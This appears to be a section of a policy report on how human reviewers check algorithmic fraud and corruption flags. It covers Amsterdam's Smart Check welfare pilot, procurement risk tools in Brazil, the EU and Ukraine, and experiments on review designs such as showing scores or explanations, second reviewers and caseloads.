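The two experiments differ more in what could be known in advance than in the quality of the officials. The property researchers had 4,916 valuations by assessors to learn from before they set up their algorithms. Nobody had an equivalent list of firms and their true evasion, so the audit score relied on general warning signs. Fraud offices usually lack such data too, because they learn the truth only about the people they investigate. The audit inspectors were also highly skilled, while the property officials had less training and lower pay than the assessors.

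### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare office tried to learn from past investigations. A caseworker checks each welfare application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

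*Researchworthiness*, the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry on the model, describes the planned review. The model labelled an application as worth investigating or not, and an employee of the enforcement department checked whether the label was right. If it was, a second employee investigated the application and gave an opinion, and a third, from the income support department, made the decision. Staff received training and written instructions on avoiding automation bias, and the model showed which data had led to each label. An income support employee could also send on an application that the model had not flagged.

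*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, analyses a model that scored welfare applicants on 15 facts about them and flagged everyone above 0.56. The newsroom obtained the code, and the city ran tests at its request. The model was trained on past investigations, in which staff had labelled more than half of the people "investigation-worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers referred only about 7% of applicants for investigation.

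A threshold of 0.56 means something quite different in those two settings. If half of all applications deserve investigation, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that this one does, or odds of 1.27 to 1. To carry the score over to a group in which only 7% do, one multiplies the odds by 0.07/0.93:

1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%

To keep its original meaning, the threshold would have had to be about 0.94. This calculation is rough because the 7% reflects what caseworkers flagged, not a measured true rate, and the model's scores may not have been exact probabilities. But it is consistent with the newsroom's view that the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise.

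The biases were harder to fix. Amsterdam wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of applicants in each group. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. By another measure, the same model looked unfair to Dutch applicants, because 39.6% of its flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

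The city also ran the bias test on its own caseworkers, which few agencies do. They erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam then gave some groups more weight and others less in the training data until the gap by nationality nearly disappeared. In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

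The city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Officials had planned to start in March, but the Dutch Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. Sources also differ on whether caseworkers kept screening the same applications for comparison or the model replaced them entirely at that stage.

The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than other applicants.

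The three-person review could prevent a wrong flag from leading to a wrong refusal, but the applicant still lost time and may have been paid late. The review may also have distorted the bias test, which counted a flag as wrong when staff judged it undeserved. If staff gave Dutch applicants the benefit of the doubt more readily than foreign ones, more flags on the Dutch would have counted as wrong, and the model would have looked biased against them. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the city's figures could not rule it out.

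The project team wanted another 12 months, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. It went back to its caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It has promised a report on those biases but has put it off several times.

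### What the people knew that the software did not

In all four places, officials improved on the software when they had information it lacked. Senegal's audit inspectors knew firms that hardly appeared in any database. Dakar's valuers were most useful in the poorer streets and where they had spoken to an owner. In Michigan, about 1,000 findings did not hold up after someone reached the claimant. Australia's old compliance officers had worked similarly, asking the person and then the employer.

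Officials' involvement changed little where they had only the same figures as the software and the same instructions for reading them. A Michigan investigator who divided a quarter's pay by 13 could work carefully and still repeatedly confirm false accusations. More time, more training or a second signature would not have helped, because every reviewer would have done the same division. Most of the people who could see that the rule was wrong, such as the Australian tribunal members, were outside the review. They could cancel individual debts but had no power to cancel the rule.

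Amsterdam fits this account less well. Its caseworkers saw the whole application and the model used 15 facts, yet neither was clearly better at choosing whom to investigate. Perhaps the extra information helped little at that first stage, and the useful facts came out only when an investigator called the applicant in.

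## Reviewing corruption alerts in public contracts and audits

An official can often settle doubts about a benefit claim by asking for a bank statement. Corruption in public contracts seldom leaves such a document, because the buyer's official and the supplier have agreed to it and both want the file to look ordinary. Software therefore searches for indirect signs in the tender, the public invitation to firms to compete for a contract.

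### Scoring one tender

Suppose a regional hospital invites bids for an ultrasound scanner with an estimated price of €400,000. The software runs five common tests, each with a threshold that someone chose in advance.

| Test | Raises a flag if | The hospital's tender | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short deadline | firms have fewer than 14 days to bid | 8 days | Yes |
| Tailored specification | fewer than 3 models on the market meet every requirement | 1 model out of 12 | Yes |
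| Single bidder | only one firm bids | 1 bid | Yes |
| Repeated winner | the winner took over half of the buyer's similar contracts in three years | 5 out of 7 | Yes |
| Linked owners | two bidders share an owner, director or address | no second bidder to compare | No |

The software can run the first two tests as soon as the hospital publishes its notice, while there is still time to change the notice. It can run the others only once the bids are in. A corrupt buyer could have asked the supplier to arrange a second bid from a friend's firm, which would have removed the single-bidder flag. The linked-owners test would have caught this only if the company register showed the connection.

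The Ukrainian finance ministry's *Порядок застосування автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024) sets the order in which auditors review flagged purchases. The software counts the flags on each purchase and puts those with four or more in rank 1, three in rank 2, two in rank 3 and one in rank 4. Each indicator also has a high, medium or low priority. Auditors start with rank 1 purchases that have a high-priority flag, then review those in ranks 2, 3 and 4 with a high-priority flag, and finally those in the first three ranks with only medium- or low-priority flags.

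The hospital's tender would go to the front of the order if any of its four flags had high priority. If all four were medium, it would come after every purchase with a high-priority flag. The order leaves out purchases whose only flag is medium or low.

### Why a flag proves little

The hospital may have done nothing wrong. Perhaps its old scanner broke down, which would explain the deadline, and the probes it already owns fit only one brand. The need to match those probes would explain why the specification suits one model, and why only one dealer bids and wins year after year.

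Counting flags ignores this overlap. Suppose 2% of tenders are corrupt and each flag is three times as common in corrupt tenders as in clean ones. Four independent flags would multiply the odds of corruption by 81 and raise its chance to 62%. But if three of them come from the same fact about the probes, the hospital's tender effectively has two flags. These multiply the odds by nine and give a chance of 16%, though the tender would still be in rank 1.

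Some flags are too common to reveal much about any particular tender, though a government can use their overall rate to help judge the health of its market. *Звіт про результати аналізу щорічного звіту* (2026), a review by Ukraine's Accounting Chamber (Рахункова палата), the state's external auditor, reports that 82% of the 179,260 open tenders held in 2025 under the wartime rules had a single bidder. Even if every corrupt tender had a single bidder, the flag could multiply the chance of corruption by no more than 1.22 (1 divided by 0.82), for example from 2% to 2.4%. Single bidding is also common in the European Union, where between 22% and 56% of contracts had one bidder in 21 of the 27 member states, a level the European Commission rates as unsatisfactory competition.

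An agency would normally test its indicators against proven cases of corruption, but there are too few of them. TI Ukraine, the national branch of the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, set up DOZORRO, which it describes as a portal and a network of civil groups that look for violations in public purchases and report them to auditors and the police (TI Ukraine, 2023). In a presentation of the network's work, TI Ukraine counted more than 35,000 appeals to the authorities, 3,700 "wins" and 48 criminal proceedings. That is about one proceeding for every 730 appeals, and opening a proceeding does not prove corruption.

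Forty-eight cases are too few to show which of a dozen indicators work. They are also a skewed sample, because people tend to investigate tenders that already look suspicious. Designers therefore rely instead on something easier to confirm, such as whether the tender broke a procurement rule. Brazil and Ukraine both do this, with very different results.

### Brazil's ALICE

ALICE is a program run by Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor. Its name abbreviates the Portuguese for "analyser of tenders, contracts and notices". *ALICE*, a paper by CGU auditors Borges, Belga and colleagues, describes how it works. Every day the program collects about 500 tenders from government purchasing portals and applies 37 automated tests. Some search the text for clauses that could shut out competitors, others check firms against databases such as the register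 of banned suppliers, and one compares prices with past government purchases. CGU has about 1,157 audit staff, too few to read every tender.

ALICE emails its findings to more than 900 people in 312 public bodies. At the end of 2024, 45% of its users worked for CGU and 26% for bodies that CGU audits, so some alerts reach the organisation that wrote the tender. For the most serious alerts, ALICE also opens an audit task at CGU, where auditors confirm or reject the suspicion. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as eight days, while a conventional audit takes 400 days on average.

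A good alert can be easy to check. Nova Lei Licitação, a Brazilian website on procurement law, gives the example of a tender for half-litre bottles of mineral water at 147.65 reais each. But reviewers often disagree about what counts as a fair price. Muniz, Montenegro and colleagues report in *Inovações na análise de preços do sistema ALICE* that CGU had no standard way to establish the market price, and that auditors' methods differed between regional offices and even within the same team, so whether a high price led to an enquiry could depend on which auditor reviewed the alert.

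In 2025 the internal control office of Brazil's defence ministry received 127 ALICE reports, of which 29 contained an alert, according to the Ministério da Defesa's *Relatório de Consultoria* (2026). The office judged one alert well founded and dismissed the other 28.

Staff must log every report, whether or not the alert is well founded, and a supervisor checks that the evidence is sufficient. If the alert is well founded, the office sends written advice to the unit that runs the tender, which can then amend or cancel it. The ministry used to treat this work as auditing, but now classes it as consultancy and has moved it entirely to its guidance office. This probably makes it easier for purchasing staff to accept a correction, but the unit under suspicion decides how to respond.

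The office also gives a reason for each dismissal in a separate table, the Ministério da Defesa's *Matriz de Evidências*. Of its 30 entries, 17 concern one test at one unit, the armed forces hospital. The test looks for tenders that require bidders to hold a certificate of good manufacturing practice for medicines, which can shut out competitors. In 16 of the 17, the reviewers found that the hospital asked for the certificate only after it had chosen the winner. In the other, the tender did not require the certificate.

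These dismissals look right, and an outsider can check them because most cite the clause that the software misread. But the same test flagged the same hospital in eight months. Borges and colleagues write that CGU reviews its tests and switches off the weakest. Either the ministry did not report this test, or CGU kept it because it works elsewhere. Repeated false alarms like these are a likely cause of alert fatigue.

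The table also differs from the report on two alerts. It omits one that the report counts in June, and it marks all five December alerts as unfounded, although the report counts one of them as well founded. The report says ALICE has greatly expanded the ministry's ability to detect irregularities, which is hard to reconcile with one well-founded alert in a year. These figures cover only one ministry, though, so they are weak evidence of how ALICE performs on the other tenders it analyses.

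### The European Commission's Arachne

Arachne is a European Commission tool that gives risk scores to projects, contractors and beneficiaries that receive EU money. National authorities can use it for free and send the Commission their data on projects and payments. Arachne combines this with company ownership and accounts from Orbis, a commercial database, and lists of politicians and sanctioned people from another, World Compliance. An authority can then see, for example, that a grant recipient and its supplier have the same owner.

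The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on ARACHNE* (2025) covers farm spending, where national paying agencies hand out the money and receive the alerts. The Commission stresses that an alert does not prove error or fraud and does not exclude anyone from funding. Agencies are supposed to weigh it with their other information. They mostly use Arachne to check applicants' eligibility and to choose which ones to inspect on site.

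By September 2024, 11 member states were both uploading farm data to Arachne and using the results. Three more uploaded data without using the results, and the other 13 had only received or requested introductory training. In a Commission survey that drew 25 replies from states and agencies, 15 said they used Arachne, and eight of these had made it compulsory in their own procedures. A third of the 15 said it had led them to irregularities or fraud, and the vast majority were satisfied with it.

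Five replies out of 15 is a modest success, and it is impossible to say how much work it took. The Commission's usage statistics count users and sessions, not how many alerts officials read, pursued or dismissed. The Commission concedes that Arachne produces so many indicators that it is hard to use without a thorough understanding of it. Results also arrive only once a week after an upload, which can delay payments, so an agency facing a payment deadline has a strong reason to pay before reading the alert.

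Arachne is more widely used in the EU's pandemic recovery fund. According to *EU auditors raise fraud concerns over EU's €650m Covid recovery fund*, a Brussels Times report on the European Court of Auditors' findings, 65% of the national bodies that implement or audit the spending used it. The auditors still considered fraud detection weak. From the 2028–2034 budget, member states will have to supply data to its successor, Arachne+, according to the European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?*. This requirement should make the ownership links more complete, but it does not oblige anyone to act on a flag.

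### Ukraine's indicators and its civil monitors

Most Ukrainian public purchases above a minimum value pass through Prozorro, an electronic system whose data anyone can read. In September 2024 the finance ministry approved 13 new risk indicators, including mass disqualification of bidders and extensions of a contract's term. The software recalculates them as a purchase proceeds, and events in Prozorro can switch an indicator on or off. The software also records when each indicator was triggered and when the purchase appeared on the auditors' list, according to the ministry's *Методика визначення автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024).

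The list goes to the State Audit Service, an inspection body separate from the buyers' internal auditors. Its head, a deputy or another authorised person decides whether to start "monitoring", a check that auditors carry out through Prozorro. If the list is longer than the number of checks in its budget plan, the Service can prioritise purchases using criteria such as high price. If it finds that an indicator was triggered wrongly, it must tell the system's administrator in writing so that the formula can be corrected. A similar rule might have prevented some of the 17 entries for Brazil's armed forces hospital.

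The Service has not relied on the indicators consistently. They accounted for 1.25% of new monitoring in October 2024, 61% in December and 21% the following April, according to TI Ukraine's *Public procurement without the hype*. Auditors went back to the other grounds the law gives them for opening a check. Monitoring also tended to start late. In 2024, more than 81.8% of it began after the buyer had published a signed contract, on average almost two months after.

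In 2025 the Service monitored nearly 11,000 purchases worth 229.5 billion hryvnias, roughly a quarter of the estimated value of purchases that the economy ministry reported for the year. So auditors favor large contracts. But TI Ukraine's *Public procurement 2025* concludes that monitoring still does too little to prevent violations and pays too little attention to risk and to serious breaches. Monitoring does not cover purchases through Prozorro's electronic catalogue and defence framework agreements, which make up about 12% of the value on Prozorro.

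Auditors in Ukraine usually find violations in the tenders they check. From September 2018 to December 2019, they checked fewer than 2% of tenders and found violations in 92% of those, according to TI Ukraine's *Auditors verify fewer than 2% of tenders in Prozorro*. In a later year, they found violations in about 8,000 of the 12,191 tenders they monitored, or 66%, according to The Kyiv Independent.

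Brazil's 3% and Ukraine's 92% measure different things, so they don't show that Ukraine's flags are 20 or 30 times as precise. Brazil's defence ministry asked whether the specific alert was legally justified, while the Ukrainian auditors counted any breach they found. TI Ukraine complains that the auditors often concentrate on formal breaches, and a tender with a missing document counts as a hit even if the contract was honest. The auditors had also selected the tenders themselves, as Ivan Lakhtionov of TI Ukraine points out in *Auditors assign too few inspections*. Neither percentage is the share of flagged tenders that were corrupt, which is unknown in both countries.

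Accepting a flag may also have little effect. In 2018–2019, 61% of buyers fixed none or only some of the violations auditors found. Auditors ordered an on-site inspection in only 6.5% of the cases where monitoring had confirmed a violation.

DOZORRO's volunteers work from the same public data, but can only ask the authorities to act. According to the OECD's public-innovation observatory (OPSI), by 2019 about a third of the cases its experts had reviewed had led to a correction before the award or to consequences for those responsible afterwards. The later total of 3,700 wins from 35,000 appeals is about 11%. The two figures probably measure different things, because an appeal can be sent without an expert review. Civil monitors nonetheless look at tenders that state auditors never open, and record when the auditors ignore them.

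### When the reviewer has a stake

An official who reviews a stranger's benefits claim rarely gains anything by dismissing a flag, but a reviewer of contract flags may work near the person who wrote the tender, depend on that person's boss for promotion, or hope to join the supplier after leaving public service. The sums are also much larger, and a supplier who expects to overcharge by €100,000 can easily afford to share some of it with a reviewer.

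Nobody appeals a wrongly dismissed flag, though competitors may complain about the tender itself. Firms filed 9,750 complaints with Ukraine's competition authority in 2025, according to TI Ukraine, and the authority upheld 68% of those it reviewed, according to Ukraine's Accounting Chamber (Рахункова палата). A tender with one bidder has no losing bidder to complain, though a firm deterred by the terms may do so.

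The high share of false flags makes this worse. If honest reviewers dismiss 28 of every 29 alerts, a reviewer who takes a bribe to dismiss the remaining one raises the dismissal rate only from 97% to 100%. A manager is unlikely to notice the difference, since most of the 29 files would look much alike.

OECD OPSI's *Digital tools to monitor and predict risks*, an early description of Ukraine's automated monitoring, calls the system "incorruptible" because a platform processes the risks instead of people. This is true, at most, of the calculation, since a person still decides whether to open the file and what to write in it. Similarly, Senegal's tax inspectors could still take bribes after a formula had chosen whom they would audit.

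In its anti-corruption report for the first half of 2026 (Держаудитслужба, *Звіт за перше півріччя 2026 року*, 2026), the State Audit Service identifies the risks that auditors might interpret the rules in favor of the body they are checking or its contractors, and that officials might distort the record of a violation in exchange for a bribe. It lists low pay compared with other inspection bodies as a motive. The Service does not say how often these abuses occur.

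Before each check, auditors now sign that they have been briefed on anti-corruption law and declare whether they have a conflict of interest. Another unit reviews completed files for quality. The declaration won't stop an auditor who is willing to lie, though it makes the lie easier to punish. The quality review could catch a distorted file, but it misses cases where the head of the office never opens a check on a flagged purchase, because there is no file to review.

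### Outside reviewers, written reasons and published flags

All three remedies work mainly by making it more likely that someone else will look at a dismissed flag. Suppose a reviewer takes €5,000 to close a file, and reopening the file always exposes the bribe. If one closed file in 100 gets a second look, the reviewer loses money on average only if being caught costs more than €500,000. If one in five does, the threshold falls to €25,000. Governments can seldom impose a €500,000 penalty on an official with a modest salary, but losing the job would probably cost the official more than €25,000.

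The most obvious remedy is to send flags to someone outside the buying organisation. CGU does this for ALICE's most serious alerts, and Ukraine does it for Prozorro. But the defence ministry's alerts went to its own control office, the EU's farm alerts go to the agencies that pay the grants, and Ukraine's Agency for Restoration applies 37 indicators of its own to purchases by its regional services. Internal review has advantages, because insiders can find out in one phone call that the hospital's probes fit only one brand, and they can correct a careless notice before anyone bids. An outside auditor has to piece together such facts from documents and may suspect corruption in an ordinary purchase.

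Outsiders are also open to bribes, as the State Audit Service acknowledges. The best argument for using them is that a corrupt supplier would then have to bribe two offices instead of one. An agency can get most of this benefit and keep the insiders' knowledge if an insider explains the flag and an outsider decides whether to accept the explanation.

Recording reasons for dismissing flags takes little staff time. If software flagged 50,000 purchases a year and a reviewer needed ten minutes to explain each dismissal, the work would occupy about five full-time staff. With a table like the defence ministry's, a second reader can compare the cited clause with the tender in a few minutes, and anyone who sorts the entries can see which test keeps failing. The written reasons show that the hospital's certificate clause was lawful, but not whether it was included to favor one supplier.

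Ukraine's procedure does not require auditors to explain why they left a flagged purchase unopened. Requiring a reason for every one might be excessive, since many are minor. It would make more sense to require one whenever auditors pass over a purchase at the front of the queue for one further back. A staff shortage can explain why many files went unopened, but not why auditors skipped the most serious ones.

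Publishing the flags lets outsiders compare them with the cases auditors chose to monitor. Ukraine shows flagged tenders on a public portal, so a journalist can check which ones the auditors went on to monitor. Rival firms, local councillors and the next head of the audit office can also still see the flags that were dismissed.

Publication can also teach people how to avoid the tests. When DOZORRO launched its own indicators, the developers suggested that buyers check their tenders against them to find possible faults, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. An honest buyer would respond by lengthening a short deadline, but a corrupt buyer could do the same and keep favoring the same supplier in a way that the indicators don't measure. Publication also warns suspects while the police are still collecting evidence, giving them time to delete messages or agree on a story.

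Publishing flags can also harm honest buyers and suppliers. The Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, which worked with Prozorro to develop two indicators for contract amendments, has publicly named the authorities they flagged. One was a subsidiary of Ukrainian Railways, whose diesel contract rose from 1.46 to 1.53 billion hryvnias after five amendments. Changing fuel prices could explain an increase of about 5%. StateWatch had reason to question the contract, because two of the amendments cited an improvement in the quality of the diesel, but most readers will remember only that the buyer was on a list. If most published flags are false, most of those named will have done nothing wrong. A large state company can withstand the publicity, but a small supplier could lose a bank loan.

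Careful timing reduces these harms. Before the award, the flag can go privately to an outside auditor who can stop the tender. Once the buyer has signed, the agency can publish the flag with the reviewer's reason for dismissing it, so that the supplier's explanation appears beside the accusation, and hold back only the cases it has passed to the police. This works only if the outside auditor is quick and honest. In Ukraine, auditors have mostly stepped in after the contract was signed, so delayed publication would take away civil monitors' chance to intervene while the tender can still be changed. Early publication is probably better there, even if it causes some unfair suspicion.

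## Review designs and the evidence for them

Sending flags to outside auditors, or publishing them, puts a check on the reviewer. An agency can also change how reviewers work: what they see on the screen, how long they get for each case, whether anyone phones the claimant, and who may fix a bad rule. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that agencies should treat these choices as design decisions. Leaning on a risk score, or looking first for familiar kinds of fraud, is a predictable response to pressure. Pilots and audits should therefore test how staff use a tool as well as how accurate its model is.

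The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests remedies in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper first describes assumptions that often prove false, such as that a decision is not automated if a person signs it. It then adopts four conditions from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to override the system, the information to judge its output, the authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the job. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the agency treat the system as if it decided alone.

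Much of the paper's evidence comes from failures, such as plane crashes and a cancer tool that recommended unsafe treatments. These cases show that human checks can fail, but they seldom show that a particular remedy works.

### Showing a score, reasons or only the file

Reviewers should find it easier to know where to look in a case if the software gives a reason for its flag, not only a suspicion score. In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) compared suggestions from an opaque learned model with suggestions from fixed rules that participants could read. Participants judged 30 applications for Dutch asylum or residence permits, and on average got 23.2 right without help, 24.7 with the model and 25.8 with the rules. The researchers concluded that governments should be slow to replace readable rules with opaque models.

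Most participants were master's students, and those counted as experienced included foreign students who had once applied for a Dutch visa. Half of the software's suggestions were wrong, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the rules on the screen or the model's stated certainty. Participants also could not ask for more evidence, which is often what a fraud reviewer most needs to do.

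The closest test to fraud review involved three professional analysts who check card payments for a large online retailer. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) gave them payments that the retailer's model had scored as uncertain. About 15% were fraudulent, close to the 16% precision in the earlier example. The analysts judged 500 payments in each condition. The last column gives the range for three common explanation methods, which list the features that raised or lowered a payment's score.

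| | File only | File and score | File, score and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per payment | 79 seconds | 51 seconds | 58–67 seconds |
| Honest payments rejected | 18.7% | 12.0% | 8.0–12.1% |
| Frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% | 38.4–40.5% |
| Payments passed to a senior analyst | 5.9% | 2.2% | 2.6–3.2% |
| Decisions the analysts were sure of | 12% | 24% | 27–36% |

With the score, analysts made fewer mistakes against honest customers and let no more fraud through. Giving them reasons made them slower and more confident but no more accurate. They seemed to catch fewer frauds when given reasons, but that drop could be chance. Made-up reasons did about as well as genuine ones, even when they cited something meaningless, such as the last digits of an internet address.

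An earlier test with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had more favorable results for showing reasons, but half of its payments were fraudulent. An agency that tests a new screen on a half-fraudulent sample could get similarly misleading results.

The researchers counted ten minutes for every payment referred to a senior analyst, so fewer referrals explain about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. A retailer may welcome fewer referrals, but in a benefits office the equivalent of a referral is a call to the employer, and a score that leads reviewers to skip that call could do harm. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because the analysts worked through the conditions in order, starting with the file alone.

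The child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, in which injury admissions fell by 21%, provides better evidence for showing reviewers a score. Teams of about five social workers could open a score from 1 to 20 and were free to ignore it. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. The score used only records that the team could already look up, and the overall rate of investigation did not change. Notes from the meetings suggest that workers spent less effort on a family's history and more on what had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

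Explaining a flag seems to help reviewers only when it makes the flag easier to check. The research review *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. A fraud reviewer can check "The employer reported £900 for March and the claimant reported nothing" against a payslip, but "Age and two changes of address raised the score" gives them nothing to check.

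In a 2026 online experiment with 200 people, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*) found that explanations directly made people less likely to replace a correct judgement with an AI's wrong one. But explanations also raised people's trust in the AI and led them to place more of the responsibility on it, and both were associated with more of these errors.

Reviewers also need to know how often a score is right. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk do reoffend, but the system does not show officials that figure, and they disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Most of the agreement may concern low-risk prisoners and be justified, but an official looking at a "high risk" label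 would surely want to know how often that label is right.

### Judging before seeing the flag

Agudo and colleagues modelled two experiments on RisCanvi. In the first, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw ratings from a supposed AI, which were right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it.

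The participants who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong answer and gave a final verdict. Of these 74 people, 32 (43%) gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had the AI's view from the start. Another 10 adopted the AI's wrong answer, so the other 32 must have ended up at "medium". Wrong advice mainly made them doubt what they had seen. In a fraud office, that doubt is useful if it leads to a phone call but harmful if it leads the reviewer to suspend payments.

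The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had much the same result. First judgements were better without the AI, but 31% of those who judged before seeing its output got all three misleading cases right in the end, compared with 30% of the others. However, in an earlier study of pre-trial release by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues cite, people who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's output were the most accurate. Agudo and colleagues propose that the person decide first and use the AI as a second opinion, with a third party settling disagreements.

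Recording a first view takes time, and doctors seem to have the same worry, judging by the title of a 2023 study of ophthalmologists' opinions on ways to resist an AI's influence, *If I Had All the Time in the World*. A further difficulty in fraud review is that reviewers can already tell that something flagged a file because it is in the queue.

### Unmarked cases in the queue

An agency can weaken that signal by adding unflagged cases without saying which they are, as DWP does with Universal Credit advances. In the earlier example, though, adding 1,150 unflagged claims to the 11,500 flagged ones would still leave reviewers 91% sure that any given file was flagged. To make a file equally likely to be flagged or unflagged, the agency would have to double the queue. Only 8.5% of the files would then be irregular, and reviewers might well start missing fraud because it was so rare.

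Planting known frauds among the flagged cases tests whether reviewers miss real fraud. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends the method used in airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A fraud office could use solved cases in the same way, as long as it withdraws them before anyone writes to a claimant.

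Adding honest claims to the review queue should make reviewers slower to assume guilt, and adding planted frauds should make them slower to assume innocence. Nobody seems to have measured either effect on fraud reviewers. Reviewing honest claims also burdens the people who made them, but an agency can limit this by checking only its own records unless a reviewer finds a problem.

### Pauses, prompts and written reasons

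Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts quick acceptance. Medicine has long used such steps, for example by requiring a doctor to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. One made people decide before they saw the AI's answer. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it. Those who used the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who got ordinary explanations. The designs helped most for people who enjoy hard thinking.

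Later work has weakened this result. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the same designs also made people reject correct advice, so they did no better overall than people without an AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research that found the most effective designs are often the ones users find most frustrating.

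Rejecting more flags, both true and false, may still be worthwhile when most flags are false. Suppose a forced pause leads reviewers to dismiss another 5% of all flags. In the earlier example, that spares 485 honest claimants and lets 90 irregular claims through. At DWP's estimate of £4,800 saved per irregular claim, the agency loses £432,000. The pause is worthwhile if wrongly accepting a flag does more than about £890 of harm, as months without income easily could. If 60% of the flags were true, the same pause would not be worthwhile.

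Writing a reason takes longer than pausing, but it leaves a record that a colleague can check, as the Brazilian defence ministry's table does. Agencies should ask for a reason whether the reviewer accepts or dismisses a flag. If only dismissals need one, accepting a flag becomes less work than dismissing it.

### A second reviewer

The EDPS describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle". Reviewers can work in sequence, with one confirming or challenging the other's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. It recommends sequential review for administrative decisions that allow time for reflection, although a second reviewer who knows the first verdict may be influenced by it.

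If each reviewer accepts 80% of true flags and 10% of false ones, as before, and the agency acts only when both accept, it would act on 1,152 true flags and 97 false ones. A single reviewer would have accepted 1,440 and 970. The second reviewer would read only the 2,410 flags that the first accepted, which adds about a fifth to the reading, but another 288 irregular claims would get through.

This assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If half of the 970 false flags look justified to anyone who reads the file, the second reviewer will uphold those 485, and the agency will wrongly act on about 530 people instead of 97. As Michigan's wage averaging showed, a second reviewer is most useful with different information, for instance from a call to the claimant.

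Which decisions need a second approval also matters. RisCanvi requires a colleague's approval when an official changes the system's rating, but not when the official accepts it. This makes overruling the software more trouble than following it. A fraud office that wants to protect honest claimants should instead require a second approval before stopping payments.

Field evidence is limited. In the child protection trial, the algorithm reduced unequal treatment more in larger teams, but the agency had not assigned staff to teams at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. Amsterdam's three-person review ended with the pilot, before anyone could determine what the extra reviewers had contributed.

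### Time per case

The argument for limiting caseloads is that a reviewer who has to close a file in minutes will not wait for an employer to call back. But no agency seems to have randomly assigned some fraud reviewers fewer cases and compared the results. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure made errors larger but not more common. The study of medical reminders linked heavier loads to more dismissals, but it did not vary the load experimentally.

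A cap by itself only lengthens the queue, so the agency must also raise the threshold or hire.

Adding another half day of review to each of the 11,500 flags would cost roughly £1.8 million, based on the cost of a Universal Credit review. Adding it only to the 2,410 flags that reviewers are about to accept would cost £374,000 and would focus the effort on decisions where a mistake takes away someone's money. The child protection trial also supports targeting the extra time, since its gains came mostly from the harder cases.

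### AI assistants for reviewers

Language models can summarise a long file or filter out flags that look harmless before a person sees them. Studies of such assistants in government fraud offices seem to be lacking, so the case for them depends on related evidence. The child protection score in effect summarised a family's records in one number, and it helped by letting people think about facts it did not include.

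If an assistant removed half of the false flags in the earlier example and 5% of the true ones, the queue would shrink from 11,500 to 6,560, cutting the reading by 43%, and precision would rise from 16% to 26%. But reviewers may do worse on the remaining flags, because the false ones will be those that look most like fraud. Reviewers may also think that two independent systems have found the claim suspicious, when the second system adds almost no evidence if both use the same records.

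HMRC's Child Benefit checks show how an assistant would repeat an error in the data it summarises. An assistant that summarised the passenger data would have reported that the family had left and never come back. One with access to payroll records could have found the parent at work in Britain the following Monday. The improvement would have come from the payroll records, and a simple database query would have worked nearly as well as the assistant.

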